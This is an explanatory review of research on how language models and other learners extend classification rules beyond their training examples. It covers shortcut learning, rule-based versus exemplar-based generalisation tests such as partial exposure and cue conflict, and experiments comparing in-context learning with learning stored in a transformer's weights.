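# How fine-tuned and in-context learners apply classification rules to inputs outside the training rules

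## What does it mean for an input to fall outside the rules a model was trained on?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on its prompt, the text it receives when used. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of general text. There are then two common ways to teach it a new task from examples. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on the examples, which changes its weights. For in-context learning, a user puts the examples in the prompt, and the weights don't change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3, used as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das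 and colleagues (2026) call the two methods learning modes and compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

Some researchers doubt that in-context learning is really learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as an efficient way to activate knowledge that the model already has from pretraining. de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that it does count as learning in the mathematical sense, although the model relies on prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt without explicitly encoding what it observes. For classification, it is enough to define a learning algorithm as a mapping from a set of labelled examples to a classifier, as Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) do in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Fine-tuning and in-context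 learning both meet that definition.

A classification rule assigns a label to every input. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built a dataset of simple rules that label strings of five words or numbers "True" or "False". A typical rule is that the string contains the word "lizard". A person can write such a rule in one sentence, but the model usually gets only the labelled strings.

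Researchers usually check what a model has learned by testing it on new inputs from the same source as the training examples, called in-distribution inputs. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) defines an input as out-of-distribution when it has zero or negligible probability under the distribution that produced the training examples. A model can perform very differently on the two kinds of input. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them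 by location instead of shape.

Location was a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails on inputs where it and the intended rule give different answers. At least three rules would have solved the star-and-moon task (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no in-distribution test could have distinguished them. Shape was the right answer only because the person who set the task intended it, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

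### Four rules for one set of examples

Suppose every True string in a training set contains the word "lizard" and ends with an exclamation mark ("cup lizard march salt window!"), and every False string does neither ("green table north paper song"). Four rules fit all these examples. The rules differ in how they label two strings that are not in the training set, each of which has only one of the two features.

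| Answer True if the string... | "lizard", no exclamation mark | exclamation mark, no "lizard" |
|---|---|---|
| contains "lizard" | True | False |
| ends with an exclamation mark | False | True |
| does both (AND) | False | False |
| does either (OR) | True | True |

If only these two features count, there are no other candidate rules. Two yes-or-no features make four kinds of string, and a rule labels each kind True or False, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. The training examples fix the labels for two kinds and leave the other two open, so $2^2 = 4$ rules fit the examples. Those four rules are the training rule family in this example. The mixed strings are diagnostic inputs, which are inputs on which rules that agree on all the training examples give different answers.

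Testing one mixed string is not enough to identify the rule a model is following. If the model answers True to the string that has "lizard" and no exclamation mark, it might be following the "lizard" rule or OR. If it answers False, it might be following the exclamation-mark rule or AND. For the other mixed string, True is consistent with the exclamation-mark rule or OR, and False with the "lizard" rule or AND. Each row of the table has a different pair of answers, so testing both strings distinguishes all four rules.

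Even both answers identify the rule only on the assumption that the model follows one of these four. It may not follow any. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey, separate shortcuts that a model acquires from the examples in its prompt from "instinctive" ones that it brings along, such as a standing preference for certain label words. A model that leans towards the word "True" whenever it is unsure would answer True to both mixed strings and pass for a follower of OR. (Swapping the two labels and running the test again should expose this.)

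Rules can also use features outside the table. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model with perfect accuracy on "contains the word 'lizard'" could in principle be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that appears in no test string. They think this is unlikely given what a model will have learned in pretraining, but no finite list of test strings can exclude every rule of that kind. More ordinary gaps matter more in practice. For example, we can't tell whether the model's rule is case-sensitive without testing "LIZARD" in capitals.

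### Why the examples cannot choose among the rules

All four rules would still fit perfectly if the training set had a million more strings of the same two sorts. A single labelled string with "lizard" and no exclamation mark would eliminate two of them, and one labelled string of each mixed sort would leave only one rule. More examples help to distinguish the rules only if they cover new combinations. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) states that data always underdetermine how a learner extrapolates. The rest depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is the set of assumptions it brings to the examples. In a neural network, the sources of this bias include the architecture and any pretraining.

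Simple textbook algorithms show this without any neural network. Each string can be described by two bits, with $x_1 = 1$ if it contains "lizard" and $x_2 = 1$ if it ends with an exclamation mark. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes the standard algorithm for learning conjunctions, which starts by requiring every feature and drops feature $i$ whenever a positive example has $x_i = 0$. Every True string in the lizard data has both bits set, so the algorithm keeps both features, learns the rule $x_1$ AND $x_2$, and classifies both mixed strings as False.

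By contrast, the set covering machine, an older algorithm that *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) describes and builds on, searches greedily for the shortest conjunction or disjunction that predicts the labels. One feature is enough here, so it should stop at either "lizard" or the exclamation mark, depending on how the programmer chose to break ties. Another procedure can just as easily produce OR. It starts with a rule that accepts a string with any of the features, and drops a feature only when it appears in a False string. All of these procedures work as intended and fit the training data without error, but they produce different rules because they start from different assumptions.

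Researchers can read the preference of algorithms this small from the instructions, but with a large language model they have to infer it from what the model does with diagnostic inputs. The preference may also not be a fixed trait. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) examined models whose training sentences fitted both a rule about word order and a rule about grammatical structure. The two rules competed during training, and behavior on sentences where the rules give different answers was stable only in runs where the model fully adopted one of them. Researchers may therefore learn little about one training run from the result of another, even with the same kind of model and data.

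### Four ways of falling outside

Papers that report on "out-of-distribution" inputs have tested at least four different situations, and small changes to the lizard example produce all of them.

One kind of input outside the training rules is an unseen combination of familiar features. If we add strings to the training set that end with an exclamation mark, lack "lizard" and are labelled False, the exclamation-mark rule and OR fail, and "lizard" alone explains every label. The training set now includes strings with and without each feature, and the only missing combination is "lizard" without an exclamation mark. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used this design, called the partial exposure test, with abstract features in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*. A model sees the combinations AX, AW and BW, where only the first letter predicts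 the label, and then has to classify BX. The test shows whether a learner classifies by the one feature that explains the labels or by overall resemblance to the examples. AND also fits the enlarged lizard set, so the examples don't single out one rule, but they do give the learner a reason to prefer the shorter one, "lizard" alone.

In the original lizard data, without that addition, two rules fit the training examples but conflict on the mixed strings. These strings are unseen combinations here too, but the training evidence supports "lizard" and the exclamation mark equally. An answer therefore shows which feature the learner favours, and it can be wrong only if somebody has declared one feature to be the intended one. Si and colleagues built such cases from real text, for instance reviews in which the sentiment and the final punctuation mark both predict the label. *In-context Learning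 Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) discusses a grammatical case, a sentence whose subject is "children" but in which "sweets" is closer to the main verb. A model that takes the nearest noun as the subject will get many simple sentences right and this one wrong.

A third situation arises when a model that writes strings, rather than labels them, is given an opening that already breaks one rule of a conjunction. For example, a model trained only on strings that begin with "lizard" and end with an exclamation mark might be given a string that begins with "table". It can't fix the beginning, but it can still add the exclamation mark. Mészáros and colleagues use strings of the letters a and b, in which all the a's must come before all the b's and there must be equally many of each. The opening "bbaab" breaks the rule about order, but adding one more "a" would still make the numbers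 equal. If the model adds it, it shows what they call rule extrapolation. A classifier that follows AND answers False whenever one rule is broken, whether or not the input satisfies the other.

Finally, the rule itself can change. Ghosh and colleagues taught models an artificial language and then tested them on five related languages, made by changing one to five rules of the original grammar. In the lizard example, this would mean training a model on "lizard" and then scoring it on whether the string contains "gecko". A model can fail such a test because it learned the original rule perfectly and kept applying it. A low score is therefore not evidence of a shortcut, although it was the main evidence of one in the star-and-moon experiment.

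Results from such experiments should therefore not be pooled. In a balanced test of two conflicting rules, 50% accuracy means the model has no overall preference between the features, but in a balanced two-way test after the rule has changed, it means failure to transfer. The label "out-of-distribution" covers both cases and others. Many of Sherburn and colleagues' out-of-distribution strings, for example, keep the same rule but disguise a word, by writing "gato" for "cat" or misspelling a keyword. Ghosh and colleagues blame the contradictory findings of earlier comparisons between fine-tuning and in-context learning on inconsistent set-ups, including unequal numbers of examples, models of different sizes and fine-tuning that stopped too early. Even if these faults were fixed, treating different kinds of out-of-distribution input as the same would still cause confusion.

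Two copies of the same pretrained model may not give the same pair of answers to the mixed strings if one reads the lizard strings in its prompt and the other trains on them, even though both start from the same weights. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same labelled pairs of whole numbers, in the same order, in its prompt and as fine-tuning data. Its accuracy on new pairs was similar either way, but its labels for the rest of the number grid formed visibly different patterns, especially when there were few examples.

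## How can a test tell a rule from a shortcut?

Psychologists asked this question about people before anyone asked it about neural networks. On a rule account of categorisation, a person works out a general condition from the examples and applies it to new items. On an exemplar account, the person remembers the examples and puts a new item in the category whose members it most resembles. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) traces the difference to how a learner matches a new item with what it has stored. The rule "if something barks and is furry, it is a dog" mentions only two properties, and an animal must have both. A remembered dog is as detailed as the new animal, and the two can match to any degree.

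Learning a rule and memorising the examples can both give perfect results on the training examples. In one task from Herzog and Goldwater (2025), *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, 96 people had to learn which of 12 invented words were animals and which were plants. The animals ended in "k" and the plants in "t", so participants could either notice the last letter or memorise the list. The critical test words were training words with the last letter swapped. By the rule, "lonsint" should be a plant, but it looks almost exactly like "lonsink", which participants had learned as an animal.

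A person who calls "lonsint" an animal may have compared whole words, or may have looked for a rule and found the beginnings of words easier to notice than the ends. A single kind of test item can't separate these explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues designed a protocol that tries to separate them by varying the training examples and keeping the test the same. It works on any classifier because it requires only the classifier's answers.

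### Four quadrants, one held out

Each input in the protocol has two yes-or-no features: a discriminant, which determines the label, and a distractor, which does not. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", whatever their shape, so colour is the discriminant and shape is the distractor. Two colours and two shapes make four quadrants, and the learner doesn't see one of them, the green circles, until the test. The correct label for a green circle is "dax".

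The three training conditions differ in which of the other quadrants they include. All three have the same number of training examples, and half of the examples in each are daxes.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner's answer to a green circle | Exemplar-based learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamonds (dax), purple circles (fep) | depends on which feature it prefers | depends on which feature it prefers |
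| Zero shot | green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds (fep), purple circles (fep) | dax | undecided |

Cue conflict has the same structure as the original lizard data. A rule-based learner has to pick one of the two features, and an exemplar-based learner finds the green circle half like a dax and half like a fep. The answer shows which feature the learner favours, if any, but not which kind of learner it is. (People tend to name objects by shape, so Dasgupta and colleagues expect them to answer "fep".)

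In the zero-shot condition, none of the learner's examples is a circle. A rule-based learner labels a green circle "dax" because it has learned that colour predicts the label and has no evidence that shape matters. An exemplar-based learner gives the same answer because the green circle shares its colour with the daxes and nothing with the feps. This condition is therefore a baseline, showing whether the learner can use colour at all and whether an unfamiliar shape disrupts its classification.

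Partial exposure adds purple circles to the zero-shot training set. The set now contains feps of both shapes, which is direct evidence that shape doesn't matter, and a rule-based learner still answers "dax". For an exemplar-based learner, the green circle resembles the green diamonds in colour and the purple circles in shape. The purple diamonds share neither feature with it, so they don't help, and the learner's answer is about as uncertain as under cue conflict. It may lean slightly towards "dax" if the learner adds up the circle's resemblance to every stored example, since the training set has twice as many green diamonds as purple circles.

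### Two measures and what they gave

Let $A$ be the accuracy on the held-out quadrant after training in a given condition. The protocol yields two numbers:

$$\text{feature-level bias} = A_{\text{cue conflict}} - 0.5$$

$$\text{exemplar-versus-rule propensity} = A_{\text{zero shot}} - A_{\text{partial exposure}}$$

Feature-level bias ranges from −0.5, when the learner always follows the distractor, to 0.5, when it always follows the discriminant. The second measure is zero for a learner that ignores the extra examples, as a rule-based learner should, and rises as those examples harm its performance more.

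Dasgupta and colleagues applied the protocol to film reviews from the Internet Movie Database. The discriminant was whether the review was positive or negative, and the distractor was whether it contained the word "film", which is about equally common in both. They trained a small recurrent network (which processes text one word at a time) with 20 hidden units. Its accuracy on the held-out reviews was 19.7% under cue conflict, 84% in the zero-shot condition and 30.1% after partial exposure.

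The feature-level bias was therefore 0.197 − 0.5 = −0.303. When sentiment and the word "film" disagreed, the network classified by the word about four times in five. The exemplar-versus-rule propensity was 0.84 − 0.301 = 0.539. A network that had never seen the word "film" classified reviews containing it well, while a network that had seen it only in reviews of one sentiment did much worse. The second network's additional training reviews were consistent with classifying by sentiment alone.

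Exemplar-based generalisation accounts for only part of the 0.539. After partial exposure, an exemplar-based learner with no bias towards any feature should favour neither label and get about half of the held-out reviews right. Its accuracy would fall from 84% to 50%, giving a propensity of 0.34. The network's accuracy fell well below 50%, so its bias towards "film" probably accounts for much of the rest.

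A propensity of zero can also mislead. If "dax" is the positive label, the conjunction algorithm described earlier learns "green and diamond" in both the zero-shot and partial-exposure conditions and gets every green circle wrong, so its propensity is 0 − 0 = 0. The zero correctly indicates that the algorithm follows a rule, but that rule isn't the one about colour. The measure is informative only when zero-shot accuracy is high.

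Dasgupta and colleagues checked the measure on learners whose workings they knew. They used points in a plane, with the two coordinates as features, so that neither feature was easier to learn and the feature-level bias was zero by design. A linear classifier, which can draw only a straight boundary, had a propensity of zero. A Gaussian process, which classifies a point by its closeness to the training points, had a high propensity. Small neural networks came in between, and wider networks scored higher than narrow ones.

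They then trained image networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "mouth open" and "blond hair". Across six pairs of features, accuracy after partial exposure was never significantly better than zero-shot accuracy. The gap between the two accuracies depended on how easy each feature was to learn, but a line fitted through the results still predicted a gap for a pair in which the networks favoured neither feature. This is better evidence of exemplar-based generalisation than the film-review results, because it accounts for the networks' preference for one feature over the other.

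Removing training data could therefore improve accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues held out all the blond men in CelebA, who are rare, and trained a small network to recognise men using the other three combinations of sex and hair colour. The network classified 60.2% of the blond men correctly. When they also discarded the blond women, accuracy on blond men rose to 75.1%. In a second test, with hair colour as the label, discarding the non-blond men raised accuracy from 49.8% to 68.2%.

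Discarding data can also help for other reasons. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) analyses linear classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. A large group usually contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these skew the boundary at the small group's expense. Cutting every group to the same size restores the balance. If the features have a uniform distribution, with a hard limit on how extreme an example can be, discarding data makes no difference. Linear classifiers were the most rule-based learners in the plane experiment, so a benefit from discarding data doesn't by itself show that a learner generalises from exemplars. The explanation doesn't directly apply to the blond men, though, because the analysis assumes that the training data include at least some of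 the small group.

All these networks were small, even for their time, and none was a pretrained language model. Chan and colleagues' later test of transformers also relies on partial exposure.

### Why the correlation does not predict the outcome

A correlation between shape and label can't explain the results in the zero-shot condition, because every object there is a diamond. It may explain the results in the partial-exposure condition, where shape partly predicts the label. Every dax in that condition is a diamond, and half the feps are circles.

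Dasgupta and colleagues tested this by building other training sets with the same correlation. Let $\pi_0$ be the share of purple objects that are circles and $\pi_1$ the share of green objects that are circles. With equal numbers of green and purple objects, the size of the correlation between shape and label is

$$\rho = \frac{(\pi_0 - \pi_1)/2}{\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\pi_0 + \pi_1}{2},$$

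where $\beta$ is the share of circles in the whole set. Partial exposure has $\pi_0 = 0.5$ and $\pi_1 = 0$, which gives $0.25/\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.58$. A set with $\pi_0 = 0.825$ and $\pi_1 = 0.25$ gives 0.58 too, but its composition is quite different.

| Share of training examples | Partial exposure | Same correlation, different set |
|---|---|---|
| Purple diamonds | 25% | 8.75% |
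| Purple circles | 25% | 41.25% |
| Green diamonds | 50% | 37.5% |
| Green circles (the test quadrant) | 0% | 12.5% |

On CelebA, where facial features replaced colour and shape, networks trained on the second kind of set did almost as well on the test quadrant as networks in the zero-shot condition. The drop seen after partial exposure nearly disappeared, even though the correlation was the same. A correlation coefficient shows how often the distractor goes with the label, but it doesn't show which combinations are missing.

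Dasgupta and colleagues also conclude that their propensity measure captures something distinct from sensitivity to correlation. The evidence for that is weaker, because one in eight training examples now comes from the quadrant on which they test the network, which should help any learner. They could not have avoided this with balanced classes. Without green circles in training, $\pi_1 = 0$ and the formula reduces to $\sqrt{\pi_0/(2-\pi_0)}$, which equals 0.58 only when $\pi_0 = 0.5$, and that is partial exposure again. In the plane experiment they added far fewer examples from the test quadrant, 0.5% in one set and 5% in another, and the gap still shrank sharply along this series.

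The same problem affects attempts to stop a learner from relying on a shortcut by reducing the shortcut's correlation with the label. An experimenter can lower the correlation by removing purple circles or by adding green ones. In the plane experiment, these two methods led to different extrapolation even when they brought the correlation to the same value. On CelebA, Dasgupta and colleagues found no clear difference between them.

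### Ruling out other explanations for a wrong answer

A model that labels a green circle "fep" after partial exposure may never have learned the task. The usual precaution is to require a minimum accuracy on new inputs from the training distribution. Dasgupta and colleagues excluded film-review networks below 80% and CelebA networks below 75%. The 75% threshold is lower than it looks, because a model that ignores colour and calls every diamond a dax and every circle a fep would get all the green diamonds and purple circles right, which make up 75% of the partial-exposure distribution. Under cue conflict the same model would score 100%, so no accuracy threshold could exclude it.

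Experimenters can better detect a shortcut by checking accuracy on each training quadrant separately, because a model that relies on shape alone gets every purple diamond wrong. Good zero-shot accuracy also helps rule out a shortcut. Shape doesn't vary in that condition, so the model can succeed only by using colour. This shows that this kind of model can learn the discriminant from that kind of data, but not that it did so after partial exposure, so both checks are necessary.

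A model that has learned the task may still rely on the distractor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how well it predicts the label, from its availability, roughly how easily a model can pick it up from the input. In its experiments, deep networks could rely on a highly available feature over a more predictive one. This can happen in partial exposure, where shape alone gives 75% accuracy and colour gives 100%. A wrong answer then reflects reliance on the easier feature, which does not require the model to compare the test item with any stored example.

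Cue conflict controls for a model's preference for one feature over the other. If the model shows no preference when both features predict the label perfectly, a preference is less likely to explain its errors after partial exposure. Experimenters can also swap the roles of the two features, as Dasgupta and colleagues did when they used "male" and "mouth open" each as discriminant and as distractor. A model that finds one feature easier should do well in one arrangement and badly in the other, whereas a model that relies on overall resemblance should lose accuracy in both.

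The control is less reliable when the features are not fully separated. Researchers in computer vision have often tested networks on pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, and many concluded that the networks preferred texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the supposed texture in these pictures also included colour and pieces of outline. People in the comparison group answered by choosing an icon, which may have nudged them towards shape. The film reviews could have a similar flaw. Reviewers who write "film" may write "movie" less often, or differ in style in other ways, and the network could have learned any of these differences. A cleaner test would add or delete the word "film" and leave the rest of the review unchanged.

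Even when a cue conflict clearly shows which of two features a model relies on more, the other feature isn't necessarily the right one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. It defines one feature as a shortcut with respect to another if the model wrongly relies more on the first, as shown by its performance on inputs where the two conflict. As with the stars and moons, whether that reliance is wrong depends on what somebody intended.

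If the model has learned the task and has no strong preference, a remaining gap between zero-shot and partial-exposure accuracy suggests that it generalises by resemblance. But Hahn and Chater warn that items on which a rule and similarity disagree are more useful for refuting an account than for supporting one. An answer that violates the experimenter's rule is evidence against the learner having used that rule, but the learner might have used a different rule, or compared the item with an average member of each category rather than with particular examples. For instance, a model that adopted the rule "green and diamond", which is like AND in the enlarged lizard set, only after seeing the purple circles would pass the zero-shot test, fail the partial-exposure test and look exemplar-based.

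The remedy is to use more kinds of test item and compare the whole pattern of answers with what each account predicts. In a study of how people sort striped and plain shapes, *Investigating interactions between types of order in categorization* measured how far participants' answers were from those predicted by four strategies: a rule about the pattern, a rule about the shape, similarity to the closest stored item, and guessing. Herzog and Goldwater included words that only one strategy could classify. Only the rule can sort a word with a new stem and a familiar last letter, and only resemblance to a word on the list can sort a word that has a familiar stem and ends in "g". Such items let an experimenter find positive evidence for a strategy instead of inferring it from the failure of another.

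### What answers cannot show about the computation

If a model passes all of these tests and labels every green object "dax", a rule describes its behaviour, but the model doesn't necessarily contain that rule. Hahn and Chater illustrate the difference with planets, which move according to Newton's laws without representing them, and motorists, who stop at red lights because they know the traffic rules. A stored rule causes the behaviour only in the motorists' case.

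Hahn and Chater also show that similarity can imitate any rule. For any rule $R$, the distance between two items can be defined as 0 if $R$ gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. A learner that copies the label of the nearest stored example will then give the same answers as the rule, provided it has stored an example of each label. This measure is contrived, but they also give a more natural case. The rule "at least two of long legs, angular body and spots" gives the same answers as comparing an animal with a typical member that has all three properties and accepting a match on at least two. A network with a single layer of weights also gives the same answers. On Hahn and Chater's definition, standard neural networks are neither rule-based nor similarity-based, because they don't match a new input with stored representations.

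Dasgupta and colleagues use "rule-based" in a weaker sense, calling a learner more rule-based the fewer features it uses. This definition suits a behavioural test because an experimenter can change a feature and see whether the answer changes. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, had already criticised a definition of this kind for treating a consequence of rule-based or similarity-based processing as the definition. Psychologists wanted to know what process produced the answers, and the number of features used was supposed to be evidence about that process.

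Rule-based and similarity-based classification may come from the same process. Tenenbaum argues in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* that abstracting rules and comparing exemplars are both special cases of Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs hypotheses by how well they explain the examples. On this view, the same learner can look rule-based in one situation and similarity-based in another. A gap between zero-shot and partial-exposure accuracy would then show how the learner responded to those training examples, but not that it has a separate mechanism for storing exemplars.

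More behavioural data would not always help. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two networks whose outputs, when read at a fixed delay, have the same probabilities for every input. One has feedback connections and the other passes signals in one direction only. A measure of how far a system's parts work as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the second. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the networks apart, but recording a single unit inside the network can distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

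## Do transformers generalise differently from their context and from their weights?

The networks that Dasgupta and colleagues tested could learn from the training examples only through their weights. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can also use examples in its input. It does this through attention, an operation that compares each position in the input with others and retrieves information from those that match. An experimenter can therefore run the partial exposure test on a transformer in two ways, by training it on the three familiar combinations or by putting them in its prompt. Chan and colleagues did both, with the same architecture and the same kind of input, and the results differed sharply.

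### The same test by two routes

Each stimulus was a list of 64 numbers, of which the first 32 formed one feature and the last 32 formed the other. Each feature had ten classes, each with its own centre, and the numbers in each half varied randomly around the centre of that half's class. The halves had the same length and the same amount of noise, so neither feature was easier to learn. A 12-layer transformer received 12 stimuli, each followed by its label, and then a query stimulus whose label it had to predict.

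Among the familiar combinations, AX and AW share one label and BW has another. A rule-based learner should therefore give the held-out combination, BX, the same label as BW.

To test learning from weights, Chan and colleagues trained the model from scratch on queries of the three familiar kinds, keeping each kind's label fixed. The 12 pairs before the query were random and gave no information about it, so the model had to store the labels in its weights. The model gave BX the label of BW every time, in all ten training runs.

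To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues first had to train a model to use its context. Each training sequence contained three kinds of stimulus, four times each, and the query was another stimulus of one of these kinds. Labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them did not help. A model could solve these sequences by matching either a single feature or the whole stimulus, so the training favoured neither rules nor exemplars. Chan and colleagues then put AX, AW and BW in the context and asked for the label of BX. The model gave the two labels equally often, as an exemplar-based learner should.

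An even split could also come from guessing. The context included a third label, with its own examples, to rule this out. A model that was guessing would have chosen that label about a third of the time.

Both models started as untrained networks, so the experiment compares in-context learning with training from scratch, not with fine-tuning a pretrained language model.

### A margin and a vote

Chan and colleagues measured this difference but did not derive it from how transformers learn. Two textbook procedures suggest a possible cause. The calculation below is an illustration, not a model of a transformer. It leaves out the third label and codes each feature as −1 or 1:

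$$AX = (-1, 1), \quad AW = (-1, -1), \quad BW = (1, -1), \quad BX = (1, 1).$$

Suppose that learning from weights works like drawing the line with the widest margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest example. A linear classifier approaches this line if it trains for long enough with the usual loss function. The line $x_1 = 0$ is at a distance of 1 from all three training examples. The line $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ also separates the two labels and puts BX with AX and AW, but it is only $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ away from AW and BW. The line with the widest margin is $x_1 = 0$, which uses only the first feature and puts BX on the same side as BW.

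Now suppose that a model reading the examples in its context lets each of them vote for its own label. A vote has weight 1 if the example matches the query completely, and the weight shrinks by a factor $s$ for each feature that differs. BX differs from AX and BW in one feature and from AW in both, so the share of the vote for BW's label is

$$\frac{s}{s + s^2 + s} = \frac{1}{2 + s},$$

which is about 45% for $s = 0.2$. Chan and colleagues showed BW twice as often as the other stimuli, to make the two labels equally common. BW then has two votes, and the share becomes $2/(3+s)$, or 62.5%.

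They also ran the test without repeating BW and saw the same pattern of results, although the vote predicts a difference of 17 percentage points. A plain vote is therefore only an approximation. A learner that used only the best match for each label would fit these results better, because AX and BW each match BX on one feature, however often they appear.

### Why earlier networks looked exemplar-based

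The finding that transformers generalise by rules from their weights conflicts with earlier work by Dasgupta and colleagues, whose networks also learned through weight changes but relied on exemplars to varying degrees. The two papers share an author and a test but differ in almost everything else.

| Inputs | Network | Preference between the features | After partial exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | small feedforward networks | none, by design | between rule-based and exemplar-based |
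| Film reviews | small recurrent network | strong, for the distractor | accuracy fell from 84% to 30.1% |
| Celebrity photographs | image networks of several sizes | varied with the pair of features | accuracy fell, with a gap predicted even without a preference |
| Two 32-number vectors | 12-layer transformer | none, by design | fully rule-based |

The film reviews are the weakest evidence of a conflict, because the network was strongly biased towards the word "film". The photographs are stronger evidence, but a network has to extract from the pixels whether a mouth is open, whereas the transformer received each feature in its own half of the stimulus.

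The experiment with points in a plane is the closest comparison, since Chan and colleagues describe their stimuli as a 64-dimensional version of those points. Both designs keep the features separate and equally easy to learn, so neither factor explains why the small networks were intermediate and the transformer was fully rule-based. The experiments also differed in architecture and amount of training. The small networks learned from 300 points in each class, while the transformer trained for 200,000 steps on 32 sequences at a time. Neither paper varied these factors one by one. Greater capacity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because wider networks in the plane experiment were more exemplar-based, and the transformer was much larger than any of them.

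The margin calculation suggests that the outcome may instead depend on what a network computes from the two features. When Dasgupta and colleagues gave a linear classifier the product of the two features as a third input, it no longer behaved like a rule-based learner. Penalising large squared weights reduced this effect, and penalising large absolute weights removed it.

The same happens in the illustration. The product $x_1x_2$ is −1 for AX and BW, and 1 for AW and BX. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the three inputs plus a constant, and it must be at most −1 for AX and AW and at least 1 for BW. Among the solutions that meet these requirements, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights has the widest margin.

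| Weights on $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1x_2$ | Constant | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Score for BX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 0, 0$ | $0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 (label of BW) |
| $\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}$ | $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.33 (label of AX and AW) |

Once the learner can use the product, the one-feature rule no longer has the widest margin. Only a learner that keeps the absolute weights small still learns that rule. A network with hidden layers can compute products and other combinations of its inputs, so the margin argument explains the transformer's behaviour only if training somehow kept it from using them to classify. Chan and colleagues did not look inside the network to check.

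### A similar split in a task about order

A second experiment makes it less likely that the difference between context and weights is specific to partial exposure. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, used transitive inference, a task from psychology. A learner sees only neighbouring pairs: A ranks above B, B above C, and so on down to G. It is then tested on whether it ranks B above E. The training examples don't establish that the relation is transitive, so the answer shows the learner's bias more than its ability.

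Geerts and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers, using images of handwritten characters as the items. When the ranking stayed fixed during training, so that the model could store it in its weights, the model ranked non-neighbouring pairs above chance at every distance. It was more accurate for items further apart, as people and animals are. When each sequence had new items in a new order, and the context listed all the neighbouring pairs, the model ranked the listed pairs perfectly but did not make transitive inferences.

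Geerts and colleagues traced this second model's behaviour to an induction circuit, a known arrangement of attention operations that finds an earlier match to the current input and copies what came after it. Copying gives the order of B and C, which appear as a pair in the context, but not of B and E, which never appear together. The model did better than chance on pairs with A or G, but these need no chain of inferences, since A appears only as the higher item and G only as the lower one.

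Geerts and colleagues explain transitive inference with an argument similar to the margin argument. In a linear model, keeping the weights small favours giving each item a single number, its rank, over memorising each pair separately. The ordering of numbers is transitive, and a bigger gap between two ranks gives a clearer answer.

Two further results show that in-context learning can do more than copy. The model learned transitive inference in context when its training queries included non-neighbouring pairs. It also made transitive inferences after training on a different task, which was to infer a linear function from examples in its context. After this training, the model showed no induction circuit, and its internal states arranged pairs by their distance in the ranking, much like those of the model with the fixed ranking.

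Geerts and colleagues also report that large language models made more transitive inferences when a problem agreed with real-world knowledge than when it contradicted it. They take this as a contrast between weights and context. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the small models, because a language model that has already learned the right order can answer without inferring it.

### What training teaches a model to do with its context

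Chan and colleagues obtained rule-based generalisation from context by changing the training. The new training sequences were themselves partial exposure tests, in which the correct label for BX was always the label for BW. The model then followed the rule every time on held-out sequences. The architecture can therefore use a rule in context, but only the second training regime led it to do so. It is less clear how general the learned behaviour was. If the first feature always determines the label, a model can succeed by ignoring the second, without learning to work out from the examples which feature to use.

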